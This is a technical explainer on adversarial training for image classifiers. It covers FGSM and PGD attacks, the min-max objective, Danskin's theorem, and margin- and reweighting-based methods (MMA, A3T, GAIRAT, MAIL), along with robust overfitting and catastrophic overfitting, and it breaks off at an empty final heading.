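### The exact loss for logistic regression

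For a linear classifier, one can write down the loss after the worst possible perturbation. Let y be +1 or −1, so that the ordinary loss is ln(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))). The attacker wants to make y(w·x + b) as small as possible. Setting δᵢ = −yε·sign(wᵢ) lowers it by ε|wᵢ| for each coordinate, and no allowed change lowers it further. The total reduction is ε‖w‖₁, so the adversarial loss is

ln(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))).

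In the example, the input has a score of 2 and a correct label of +1, ‖w‖₁ is 10 and ε is 0.25. The adversarial perturbation lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁, or 2.5, which raises the exponent in the loss from −2 to 0.5 and the loss from 0.127 to 0.974.

The formula printed in Goodfellow's paper multiplies the whole exponent by y, including ε‖w‖₁. This is right for y = +1, but it reverses the sign of the penalty for y = −1. A negative example with a score of −2 should also have an adversarial loss of 0.974, but the printed formula gives 0.011. Charles and colleagues derive the corresponding formula for Euclidean perturbations, which has the correct sign and uses the Euclidean norm of w in place of ‖w‖₁.

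The adversarial loss resembles L1 weight decay, which adds a penalty λ‖w‖₁ to the training loss. Both push weights towards zero, but the push from weight decay stays the same however well the model classifies the data. In the adversarial loss, ε‖w‖₁ is inside the logarithm, so the push on each weight is ε times the training example's gradient weight. In the example, this is 0.25 × 0.62, or about 0.16, and it would fall to about 0.0001 if the score were 10 with the same weights. The penalty therefore almost disappears once the model classifies the perturbed example confidently. If the model is too simple to do so, the penalty remains and adversarial training makes its underfitting worse.

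Weight decay also overestimates the damage an attacker can do to a deep network or to a classifier with many classes, because one perturbation usually can't align with every weight vector at once. On MNIST, adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, but an L1 weight decay coefficient of a hundredth of that, 0.0025, was already too large when applied to the first layer. It left the maxout network with more than 5% error on its own training set. Smaller coefficients allowed the network to train but brought no improvement.

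### How attacks widen the margin

Ordinary training can reduce the loss without moving the boundary. Doubling every weight in the example raises the score to 4 and lowers the ordinary loss from 0.127 to 0.018, but the distance to the boundary is still 0.2. The adversarial loss rises from 0.974 to 1.313 because that distance is smaller than the budget of 0.25. To lower the adversarial loss, training has to change the direction of the weights or shrink them.

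Charles and colleagues studied how much adversarial training speeds up the training of linear classifiers on linearly separable data. Let γ be the largest Euclidean margin that any linear classifier can achieve on the training set, and suppose the attack can move each example by at most ε, where ε < γ. For logistic regression, gradient descent on adversarial examples recomputed at each step reaches a margin of ε in a number of steps polynomial in 1/(γ − ε). Ordinary gradient descent also approaches the largest margin eventually, but it can need exponentially many steps to reach a margin of ε.

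They illustrate the slow case with a single training example at (1, 0), labelled +1, and starting weights that point along the second coordinate. With starting weights of (0, 5) and a step size of 1, ordinary training has to raise the first weight to 10.3 to reach a target margin of 0.9. It never changes the second weight, because the example's second coordinate is zero. This takes about 30,000 steps, because the steps shrink as the score grows. An attack with a budget of 0.9 moves the example against the weight vector, at first along the second coordinate. Training on these attacked examples lowers the second weight while raising the first, and reaches the target after seven steps.

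A simpler proof covers the perceptron, which changes its weights only after an error. Suppose no training input is longer than 1. Each update on an adversarial example increases the component of w along the best separator by at least γ − ε, and increases the squared length of w by at most (1 + ε)². After T updates, the component is at least T(γ − ε) and the length is at most √T(1 + ε). The component cannot exceed the length, so T is at most ((1 + ε)/(γ − ε))². With γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, the perceptron makes at most 25 updates before every training example has a margin of at least 0.25.

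Adding fresh adversarial examples is not enough without the gradient steps. Charles and colleagues also considered a learner that, in each round, may pick any linear classifier that fits the clean data and all the adversarial examples so far. In the worst case, its margin can stay small for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. A high-dimensional space has room for a huge number of badly tilted boundaries, and each round of attacks may rule out only one of them. (Dasgupta's thin arcs made active learning slow for the same reason.)

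Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved a related result in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*. In adversarial training with Euclidean perturbations, the direction of the weights approaches that of the largest-margin classifier at a rate of about 1/√T after T steps, compared with 1/log T for training on clean data. Halving the remaining difference in direction therefore takes about four times as many steps with adversarial training, while training on clean data takes the square of the number of steps so far.

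In experiments on a synthetic dataset and on two species from the Iris flower dataset, Charles and colleagues saw margins grow quickly up to ε and then more slowly. None of these proofs covers deep networks, or data on which the budget exceeds γ and so no linear classifier can get every perturbed example right.

### The min-max objective and projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, left out the clean half of Goodfellow's loss and stated the aim of adversarial training as one optimisation problem:

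min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎[ max over δ ∈ S of J(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here S is the set of allowed perturbations and E is the average over the data. The inner maximisation carries out the attack, and the outer minimisation trains the network. FGSM training approximates the problem by treating the loss as linear in δ.

If the largest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause on an input is below ln 2 (about 0.693), the correct class always has more than half the probability, so no allowed perturbation causes an error. This guarantee only holds for the true maximum loss, which an attack may fail to find.

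To get closer to the maximum, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts at a random point in the allowed region and repeats the step

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y))),

where α is now the step size and Π returns the result to the allowed region. For the max norm, Π simply clips every pixel to within ε of its original value. Suppose a pixel has an original brightness of 0.5, ε is 0.3, and the random start puts the pixel at 0.62. If the gradient stays positive, steps of 0.01 bring it to the limit of 0.8 after 18 steps, and Π cancels any further increase. Unlike FGSM, PGD computes a new gradient at each point, so it can follow a loss surface that curves.

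On MNIST they used 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, with brightness measured from 0 to 255, they used seven steps of 2 with ε = 8. In both cases the steps add up to more than ε, so the attack can reach the edge of the region. Rivas and Frank's training attack, by contrast, had a nominal budget of 0.3 but took only ten steps of 0.01 from the unperturbed input, so it never moved a coordinate by more than 0.1.

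The loss of a deep network can have many local maxima, and PGD may stop at a poor one. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The runs ended at many maxima that were far apart but had similar losses, with no extreme outliers. They conjecture that no attack that relies on gradients will find much better maxima, so a network that withstands PGD should also withstand other gradient-based attacks. They acknowledge that their experiments can't rule out isolated maxima with much higher losses.

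*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) raises a different objection, that the loss is the wrong thing for an attacker to maximise because a perturbation can cause a high loss without causing an error. Suppose that, with ten classes, one perturbation gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one other class 0.09 and the rest 0.10 each. The prediction is still correct, but the loss is 2.21. Another perturbation gives the correct class 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51, which is an error with a loss of only 0.71. An attack that maximises the loss would select the first perturbation and miss the error.

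Robey and colleagues therefore have the attacker try each wrong class in turn and maximise the amount by which its score exceeds the correct class's score. Training still minimises the ordinary loss. On CIFAR-10, this gave about the same robustness as standard adversarial training. The example also depends on a loss well above ln 2, so the problem matters most for inputs on which the model is not yet robust.

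### Danskin's theorem and its conditions

The training loop finds a bad perturbation δ and holds it fixed while it updates θ. But the worst perturbation depends on θ, so it isn't obvious that this update lowers the worst-case loss. In the logistic case, we can check by comparing two gradients. Differentiating the adversarial loss with respect to wᵢ gives the gradient weight times (ε·sign(wᵢ) − yxᵢ). Holding the adversarial example x′ fixed and differentiating the ordinary loss gives the gradient weight times −yx′ᵢ. Since x′ᵢ = xᵢ − yε·sign(wᵢ), the two gradients are equal.

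Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation theory, gives general conditions under which training can treat the worst perturbation δ as fixed when computing the gradient with respect to the network's parameters θ. If the gradient of the loss with respect to θ is continuous and there is a single worst perturbation, the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at that perturbation.

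Deep networks do not meet these conditions. Common components such as rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs, make the gradient jump at certain points, but Mądry and colleagues argue that training will almost never land exactly on one. PGD also finds local maxima instead of the global one. They argue that the theorem still applies within a smaller region where the local maximum is the highest point, so the update at least makes progress against that adversarial example. It may not help against a worse one elsewhere, and *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the update can be misleading when the attack's solution is far from the best.

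A further problem arises when several perturbations tie for the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues claimed that the gradient at any one of them gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, disproved this with a counterexample. To illustrate the problem, suppose a model has two parameters, both zero, and two perturbations that produce losses of θ₁ + 2θ₂ and θ₁ − 2θ₂, which are therefore tied. If the attack returns the first perturbation, the gradient is (1, 2), and a step of size η against it lowers the first loss by 5η but raises the second, and so the worst-case loss, by 3η, however small the step. Lowering θ₁ alone would have reduced both losses.

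In its account of this result, *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that the right direction depends on all the worst perturbations. Latorre and colleagues proposed a method that estimates the direction from several adversarial examples at once. On CIFAR-10, it improved robustness faster than PGD training in the early stages. PGD training still performed better for networks with rectified linear units and batch normalisation (a standard technique that rescales values inside the network). Latorre and colleagues say current theory can't explain why.

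In practice the shortcut seems to work. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on PGD examples fall steadily during training on MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) likewise notes that the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but that adversarial training gives good robustness, at least against the kind of perturbation it uses.

### Why small networks can fail to learn

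Even a perfect optimiser can't produce a robust model if the network is too small to represent one. A straight line that separates two sets of points may still cut through the squares of allowed perturbations around them, and separating the squares may take a much more complicated boundary. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial training is clearly useful only for models with enough capacity. A linear model, for instance, cannot keep its output constant around each training point and also give different points different outputs.

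Mądry and colleagues tested how network size affects adversarial training, using MNIST with ε = 0.3. They started with a convolutional network that had two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and kept doubling its size. Small networks could learn to classify digits accurately with ordinary training, but when trained against PGD, they ended up predicting the same digit for every image.

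This outcome makes sense given the objective. A network that assigns every digit a probability of 0.1 has a loss of ln 10, or 2.30, and no perturbation can raise it. Goodfellow's undefended maxout network was 97.6% confident on average when FGSM fooled it, so the correct digit got at most 2.4% of the probability on average, for an average loss of at least 3.7 on those images. If a small network cannot learn a robust boundary, it can therefore get a lower adversarial loss by ignoring the image than by classifying clean digits well. The min-max objective has no separate term for clean images that would penalize this.

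Larger networks reached lower adversarial loss. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) found a similar pattern on ImageNet with one-step attacks, where the deeper of two models gained more robustness from adversarial training and lost less accuracy on clean images.

However, a larger network doesn't necessarily use all of its capacity. Mądry and colleagues inspected a robust MNIST network with 32 filters in its first layer and found that it used only three. Each had a single non-zero weight and acted as a threshold, setting pixels below a certain brightness to zero. A perturbation of a dark pixel disappears at this step unless it lifts the pixel above the threshold. The researchers then built these and other features of the robust network into models by hand, without adversarial training, but a simple PGD attack fooled those models on every test image.

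## Whether adversarial examples are good near-boundary training data

Labeled examples near a decision boundary can teach a model more than those far from it, but the argument for this assumes conditions that adversarial examples may not meet. An attack can move an image far past the boundary, and its original label may then be wrong. Even if the label is still correct, the attack may have reached a part of the boundary that ordinary images never come near.

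### How far past the boundary attacks go

FGSM and PGD can push an image well past the decision boundary. Goodfellow's undefended maxout network had an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers on FGSM digits, and at that confidence the wrong digit's logit is at least 3.7 higher than the correct digit's. Such an image has a large gradient weight, but a mislabelled image does too, so a large weight alone doesn't show that an image is good training data.

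For a linear classifier, where an attack ends relative to the boundary depends only on the image's starting distance from the boundary, d, and the attack's budget, ε, both measured in the max norm. If the model classifies the image correctly, the attack stops d − ε short of the boundary when d is larger than ε and goes ε − d past it when d is smaller. An image that the model already misclassifies moves deeper into the wrong region. Adversarial training moves the boundary away from the training images, so more attacks fall short of it as training goes on.

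### Stopping the attack early

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, argue that PGD makes training needlessly hard because it moves images of one class among those of another, which they call cross-over mixture. They trained a small convolutional network on two CIFAR-10 classes and plotted the outputs of its seventh layer. Clean images of the two classes formed separate groups. Attacks with 20 PGD steps mixed the groups heavily, but the groups stayed mostly separate when PGD stopped as soon as the predicted label changed.

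Friendly adversarial training stops PGD a set number of steps, τ, after the first misclassification. If no step causes a misclassification, the attack runs to the end. As τ increased, clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered test images) kept falling, while robust accuracy (accuracy on attacked test images) rose at first but levelled off at a τ of about 2. The later steps of a full PGD attack therefore lowered clean accuracy and added little robustness.

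Early stopping also helped with larger perturbation budgets. On CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training of a ResNet-18 broke down when the perturbation budget during training exceeded about 0.06 of the brightness range, or roughly 15/255. Friendly training kept a higher robust accuracy at these budgets, although with τ = 3 its robust accuracy also declined above 0.09.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, later compared friendly training with standard adversarial training under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that measures robustness more reliably than PGD alone. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a perturbation budget of 8/255, friendly training had 87.97% clean accuracy and 43.90% robust accuracy, compared with 84.86% and 44.90% for standard adversarial training. Friendly training gained about three points of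 clean accuracy, and its one-point loss of robust accuracy is close to the variation between runs.

### A separate budget for each image

Max-margin adversarial training (MMA) aims to train on examples at the decision boundary itself. In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) find the shortest perturbation that makes the model misclassify an image. They prove that lowering the loss on the perturbed image, with a suitable step size, increases the original image's margin in input space.

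Training with a fixed budget larger than the margin has no such guarantee. Suppose that moving an image a distance δ towards the boundary makes the wrong class's score exceed the correct one's by δ − 0.05, so the boundary is at δ = 0.05. An update then changes this difference to 0.5 × (δ − 0.03). At δ = 0.25, the difference falls from 0.20 to 0.11, which reduces the loss for adversarial training with ε = 0.25. But the boundary moves closer to the image, from 0.05 to 0.03.

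MMA finds the boundary by running PGD and then doing a binary search along the direction PGD found. It leaves misclassified images unperturbed, and it stops enlarging a margin once the margin reaches a limit, d_max. The training objective also includes an ordinary loss term on all the clean images. Without this term, the loss became so flat around the images that it was hard to find the boundary with PGD.

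Ding and colleagues tracked the Euclidean margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images. After PGD training with a budget of 2.5, 37.8% of the images still had margins below 0.05, while some had margins above 2.5. After MMA training, only 20.4% had margins below 0.05.

The theory also predicts that a large fixed budget does the most harm early in training, when most margins are small. PGD training on CIFAR-10 with a fixed max-norm budget of 24/255 did fail, reaching a clean accuracy of 10.90%, about the same as guessing. When the budget grew steadily from zero over 50 epochs, clean accuracy was 58.36%.

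At the usual test budget of 8/255, however, MMA had little advantage. With d_max = 32/255, its robust accuracy was 47.18%, compared with 46.47% for PGD training at 8/255, and its clean accuracy was slightly lower. Its lead was larger against attacks of 16/255, at 18.91% compared with 12.33%. TRADES, which penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images, reached 52.92% at 8/255 with about the same clean accuracy as MMA, so at that budget changing the loss helped more than placing the examples exactly on the boundary.

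### Turning misclassified images around

When a model already misclassifies an image, a standard attack moves the image further from the boundary. *A3T* (Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues, 2022) reverses the direction for these images. If the model labels a frog "truck", the attack raises the loss for "truck" instead of the loss for "frog", which moves the image back towards the boundary. Training still uses the correct label, "frog".

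The table shows where each method would place an image for a linear classifier with a budget of 0.25. Distances from the boundary are positive on the correct side and negative on the wrong side. Friendly training here takes steps of 0.02 and stops at the first misclassification, and MMA has a d_max of 0.4.

| Start | Standard | Friendly | MMA | A3T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 (not perturbed) | 0.25 |
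| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | −0.20 | −0.01 | 0 | −0.20 |
| −0.10 | −0.35 | −0.10 | −0.10 (not perturbed) | 0.15 |

A3T treats correctly classified images as standard training does, so it still moves the third image well past the boundary. The last image ends up on the correct side. Altinisik and colleagues acknowledge that such an image is no longer adversarial, and that moving it too far would make it too easy to be informative.

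In a test with 32 training points from two crescent-shaped classes, A3T averaged 83.6% clean accuracy over 50 runs, 1.2 points more than standard adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network trained with A3T reached 88.98% clean accuracy and 54.59% accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack. Altinisik and colleagues list 87.30% and 52.68% for standard adversarial training, but their clean and FGSM figures for that method are identical to those Zhang and colleagues took from an earlier paper, so the two networks may have been trained under different settings.

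### When the original label no longer fits

All these methods copy the original label, which is safe only while the budget is small compared with the differences between classes. A budget of 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. Training would pair that grey image with every label, so a model could do no better than predict how common each class is. A budget of 0.3, which Mądry and colleagues used on MNIST, can fade a digit's ink and add faint strokes elsewhere, but it can't erase the digit completely.

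Distances between training images don't establish whether a perturbed image keeps its original label. Even if two images of different classes are so far apart that no point lies within the perturbation budget of both, a person might still give a point near one of them the other's label. Ding and colleagues also cite studies in which perturbations within commonly used budgets were visible, although a visible change need not alter the class.

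If a perturbation changes an image's true class, training on the old label teaches the model to ignore a real difference. In a test that also keeps the old label, this error would count as robustness. But an attacker could exploit it by changing what the image shows without changing the model's answer.

An attack can also make the label a poor fit without making it plainly wrong. Suppose two equally common classes differ in one measurement, which is normally distributed within each class, with a mean of +1 in the positive class, a mean of −1 in the negative class, and a standard deviation of 1 in both. At 0.5, 73% of examples are positive. An attack with a budget of 0.75 can move a positive example from 0.5 to −0.25, where only 38% of ordinary examples are positive. Training still pushes the model towards certainty that the moved example is positive.

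According to Altinisik and colleagues, Dong and colleagues see this as a form of label noise that arises when attacks start from images near the boundary. One remedy is label smoothing, which gives the other classes a small share of the probability. Heo and colleagues' distillation method avoided the problem by using the teacher's probabilities instead of a copied label.

### Robust overfitting

In robust overfitting, robust accuracy on test images falls as adversarial training continues, while clean accuracy stays about the same. Rice, Wong and Kolter studied it in 2020 and suggested keeping the version of the network with the best robust accuracy instead of the last one. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) reports results for both versions of a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy against 20 PGD steps was 51.96% at its best and 46.73% at the end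 of training. Clean accuracy fell only from 86.92% to 86.62%.

Dong and colleagues attribute the fall to hard examples near the boundary. They argue that the network memorises adversarial examples whose labels don't fit, and that its boundary bends in complicated ways around them. As evidence, they showed that smoothing the labels or the network's weights reduces the problem. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because smoothing also changes how the network learns from every other example.

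*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* blames easy examples instead. When the learning rate fell at epoch 30, there was a jump in the number of training images on which ten PGD steps could not fool the network, and that number kept growing. On this view, these images dominate the later updates and leave too little influence for the few on which attacks still succeed. Yu and colleagues, whom Altinisik and colleagues also cite, likewise found that examples with small losses were responsible and proposed raising those losses.

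Altinisik and colleagues had attributed the poor clean accuracy of adversarially trained networks to misclassified images. Their method, A3T, treats these images differently, but it also suffered from robust overfitting. Its robust accuracy fell from 54.59% to 52.39%, while that of standard adversarial training fell from 52.68% to 49.31%. They concluded that the treatment of misclassified images is not the main cause of robust overfitting. Hard examples with ill-fitting labels remain a plausible cause, but the evidence doesn't rule out others.

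### A boundary that ordinary images don't reach

An adversarial example can teach the model almost nothing about ordinary images even if it lies on the boundary and has a correct label. Suppose each input has two coordinates. The first averages +1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The second averages 0 in both classes, with a standard deviation of 0.01. A classifier should use only the first coordinate, but this one computes the score x₁ + 10x₂.

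This classifier makes errors on about 0.08% of ordinary inputs. A typical positive input, at (1, 0), is only 0.1 from the boundary in Euclidean distance, and the shortest path to the boundary lowers the second coordinate by 0.099. That is about ten standard deviations, so ordinary data essentially never include such an input. Training on that input with its correct label would reduce the weight on the second coordinate. If the weight fell to zero, the distance to the boundary would grow tenfold, to 1, but the error rate on ordinary inputs would fall only to 0.04%.

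Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundaries have this form. The boundary's position there matters a great deal for inputs that an attacker has changed, but very little for ordinary inputs.

Results on ordinary images fit this distinction. In Goodfellow's experiments, adversarial training slightly reduced the error on clean MNIST digits. But on CIFAR-10, Altinisik and colleagues list a clean accuracy of 95.93% for ordinary training and 87.14% for standard adversarial training. The two-coordinate example can explain why the extra labels don't help on ordinary images, but it doesn't explain a loss that large.

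### Giving near-boundary images more weight

If images near the boundary are the most informative, training could give them more weight. GAIRAT, the method proposed in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, estimates each clean image's distance from the boundary by counting the PGD steps, κ, for which the model still classifies it correctly. With a maximum of K steps, the weight on the image's adversarial loss is

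ω = [1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K))]/2,

where λ is a constant that shifts the curve. With λ = 0 and K = 10, an image that the model already misclassifies has κ = 0 and a weight of almost 1. The weight is 0.88 at κ = 4, 0.12 at κ = 6, and 0.00005 for an image that withstands all ten steps. The method then rescales the weights within each batch. It leaves them equal early in training, when the boundary is still in the wrong place.

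The logistic and support vector machine losses already give hard examples more influence. "Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training" (GAIRAT) argues that this is not enough in adversarial training, because the model learns to prevent large losses, which makes the size of the loss a weaker guide to which images matter. The paper also reports that large networks failed to fit all their adversarial training examples within 100 epochs, and concludes that networks should devote their limited capacity to the important ones.

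The reported gains were large. On CIFAR-10, the best robust accuracy against 20 PGD steps rose from 51.96% to 57.81%, while clean accuracy fell by about one point. Against PGD+, which takes 40 steps from each of five random starts, robust accuracy rose from 51.28% to 55.61%.

GAIRAT's effect on robust overfitting was less clear. GAIRAT gives easy examples less weight, which should reduce this overfitting if easy examples cause it and worsen it if hard examples do. Between the best and last versions of the network, robust accuracy against 20 PGD steps fell by 4.05 points with GAIRAT and by 5.23 points with standard training. Against PGD+, the falls were 5.29 and 5.20 points, so the advantage disappeared.

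### What stronger attacks did to the gain

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, attacked GAIRAT with a slightly modified version of PGD. While computing the attack, they multiplied the network's scores by 10 before the softmax. This doesn't change any prediction, because the highest score stays highest, but it changes the gradient that PGD follows.

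For example, suppose that out of ten classes, the correct one has a score of 0.5, its closest rival 0.4 and the other eight 0. The attack's gradient is a sum over the wrong classes, weighted by their probabilities. The closest rival has only 16% of that weight, so most of the weight is on classes that are unlikely to overtake the correct one. Multiplying the scores by 10 raises the rival's share to 87%.

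Scaling lowered GAIRAT's robust accuracy from 53.76% to 43.89% against 20 PGD steps, and from 50.32% to 43.27% against PGD+. The same scaling weakened the attacks against a network with standard adversarial training, whose lowest robust accuracy was 46.08%, measured without scaling. GAIRAT's lowest robust accuracy was therefore about three points below that of standard adversarial training, the method it was meant to improve.

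Hitaj and colleagues attribute the apparent gain to gradient masking, in which a model still makes errors but its gradients no longer lead attacks to them. They note that 200 PGD steps barely lowered GAIRAT's accuracy, so adding steps to the usual attack would not have exposed the problem. GAIRAT's developers acknowledged that their method does not withstand all attacks equally well.

Wang and colleagues also criticise how GAIRAT measures distance, because the count κ can take only a few values and depends on the attack's path. For one image, PGD made no progress after step 14 and had not fooled the model by step 50, but a better version of the attack fooled it at step 15. GAIRAT would have given this image almost no weight.

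Their alternative, MAIL, uses the difference between two of the model's probabilities:

PM = p(correct class) − p(most likely wrong class).

PM is 0 on the boundary, positive on the correct side and negative on the wrong side. The weight, before rescaling, is 1/(1 + exp(γ(PM − β))), where γ sets how steeply the weight changes with PM and β is the PM at which the weight is one half. In most experiments, Wang and colleagues compute PM on the adversarial example.

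This rule doesn't necessarily favour adversarial examples near the boundary. For standard adversarial training, Wang and colleagues set γ to 10 and β to −0.5. An adversarial example exactly on the boundary gets a weight of 0.007, and one that the model misclassifies with near certainty gets 0.993. With TRADES, they used γ = 2 and β = 0, which gives these examples weights of 0.5 and 0.88. The table shows their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in percent, with 100 PGD steps.

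| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 84.86 | 48.91 | 44.90 |
| GAIRAT | 83.22 | 54.81 | 33.35 |
| MAIL | 84.52 | 55.25 | 44.22 |
| TRADES | 84.00 | 52.66 | 48.10 |
| MAIL with TRADES | 81.84 | 53.68 | 50.60 |

Under AutoAttack, GAIRAT was more than 11 points worse than standard training. MAIL avoided that loss, but its six-point gain against PGD also disappeared. Only MAIL combined with TRADES kept a gain, and its clean accuracy was about two points lower. On a larger network, the gain over TRADES shrank to half a point (53.90% versus 53.40%), while clean accuracy again fell by more than two points. TRADES has a setting that exchanges clean accuracy for robustness, so adjusting it might have had a similar effect.

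### Attacking only some of the images

Selection can also save computation, since attacks take most of the time in adversarial training. Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, attack only a quarter of each batch and train on the rest unperturbed. An image's chance of selection is proportional to 1/|margin|, where the margin is the correct class's score minus the highest wrong score. (A small constant prevents division by zero.) The absolute value makes the formula favour images close to the boundary on either side. A badly misclassified image, which would get a high weight in GAIRAT, is unlikely to be selected.

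They compared this rule with attacking every image, a random quarter of the images, or only those whose gradients point in nearly the same direction as the batch's average gradient. The results are percentages for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Images attacked in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after 40 PGD steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.27 | 11.55 |
| All | 78.73 | 38.02 |
| Random quarter | 71.28 | 30.23 |
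| Quarter chosen by margin | 79.32 | 40.25 |
| Quarter chosen by gradient | 73.48 | 32.19 |

The ten-point difference between margin-based and random selection is the most direct evidence here that images near the boundary are better starting points for attacks. The difference was smaller on MNIST, where margin-based selection gave 91.25%, random selection gave 88.98%, and attacking every image gave 91.14%.

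Several features of the CIFAR-10 comparison make the ten-point difference less certain. The network with no adversarial training kept 11.55% accuracy under attack, although such networks usually fall to about zero against a strong attack with this budget. The network trained with every image attacked had a robust accuracy about 11 points lower than Wang and colleagues found for the same architecture, so the baseline was weak. The random-quarter network also had lower clean accuracy than the fully attacked one, despite training on many more unperturbed images. Ye and colleagues report no repeated runs to show how much results vary. They describe AutoAttack as part of their evaluation, but their tables contain only PGD results.

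Training time also fell by a smaller proportion than the number of attacks. With ten attack steps, attacking every image takes 11 backpropagation passes per image, including the one that updates the network. Attacking a quarter of the images and also training on the whole clean batch takes an average of about 3.75, so training should be nearly three times as fast. In practice it was about 1.3 times as fast, taking 198.53 minutes instead of 255.62.

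## Why training on single-step examples can fail

Reducing the computation per attack saves more time than attacking fewer images. FGSM training takes two backpropagation passes per batch, while PGD training with seven attack steps takes eight. But a network trained with FGSM may learn to classify every FGSM example correctly while still misclassifying other inputs within the same perturbation limit, which PGD then finds.

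### How a one-step example stops being hard

Take a training image and the direction in which FGSM changes it, and let t be the distance moved, in units of 1/255. Suppose the network's score margin along this line is

m(t) = (t − 4)²/8 − 1.

At the original image, the margin is 1 and falls by 1 per unit of t. A linear approximation gives a margin of −7 at t = 8, so FGSM with a budget of 8/255 moves the full distance. But the margin stops falling at t = 4 and is back to 1 at t = 8. The FGSM example therefore has the same logistic loss as the clean image, 0.31, and is not a hard example. The network misclassifies every input between t = 1.2 and t = 6.8, and PGD with steps of 2 reaches one of these inputs on its first step.

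In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a network trained on FGSM examples with a budget of 8/255. Its accuracy dropped sharply under FGSM attacks of 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. They call this epsilon overfitting, because the network resists only certain sizes of perturbation.

FGSM training computes the loss only at the end of the step, so it doesn't prevent this shape. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that a flexible network can minimise the FGSM training loss in two ways. Its loss can be low everywhere within the budget, or low at the FGSM example but high elsewhere. They call the second solution a degenerate minimum.

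Smaller budgets limit this. In the example, the linear approximation is off by t²/8, which is 8 at t = 8 but 0.125 at t = 1. Mądry and colleagues found that FGSM training with large budgets produced networks with no robustness to PGD and poor accuracy on ordinary images. They observed that with small budgets, the loss is often linear enough that FGSM and PGD find similar examples, so FGSM is a reasonable attack to train against.

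Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had already seen one-step training fail on ImageNet in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They trained with an attack that took one step towards the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. With a test budget of 16/255, this training raised accuracy against the same attack from 29.5% to 73.9%, but accuracy against an attack that took many small steps rose only from 0.7% to 1.5%.

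### Label leaking, gradient masking and catastrophic overfitting

Label leaking means that the perturbation reveals the correct label, because FGSM uses that label to compute the gradient. For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM adds −ε·sign(w) to every positive example and +ε·sign(w) to every negative one. A more flexible network that learnt to recognise these two patterns could classify the image from the perturbation alone.

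Kurakin and his co-authors discovered label leaking when their FGSM-trained ImageNet network was much more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones. They count a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial example made using the true label but misclassifies the corresponding example made without it. The effect disappeared when the attack didn't use the true label, and also when it took many steps, presumably because its perturbations were then less predictable. They recommend computing the gradient for the network's own predicted label instead of the true one. They found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images on Goodfellow's adversarially trained MNIST network, too few for anyone to have noticed earlier.

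Their explanation may be incomplete. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports higher accuracy on adversarial images than on clean ones even when the attack did not use the true labels. It suggests that, after training on single-step examples, a step along the gradient can lower the loss for some perturbation budgets.

The degenerate minimum is a form of gradient masking, because FGSM can no longer find the network's errors by following the gradients. To check for it, Tramèr and colleagues made one-step examples against adversarially trained networks and tested them on undefended networks, which classified them easily. The trained networks' accuracy on FGSM examples therefore came at least partly from FGSM producing weak examples against them.

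Catastrophic overfitting is a sudden loss of PGD accuracy during training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, introduced the term after seeing PGD accuracy fall to 0% within a couple of epochs, even on the training images. (In robust overfitting, by contrast, robust accuracy falls gradually, and on test images.)

These problems can occur together. A network that has collapsed in this way also masks its gradients, and Teymourian and colleagues note that its FGSM accuracy can exceed its clean accuracy, which looks like label leaking. Mądry and colleagues used "label leaking" to describe their networks' failure against PGD. But the ImageNet network in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* was trained with an attack that never used the true label, and it still failed against many-step attacks, so leaked labels can't be the general cause.

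### What changes when a network collapses

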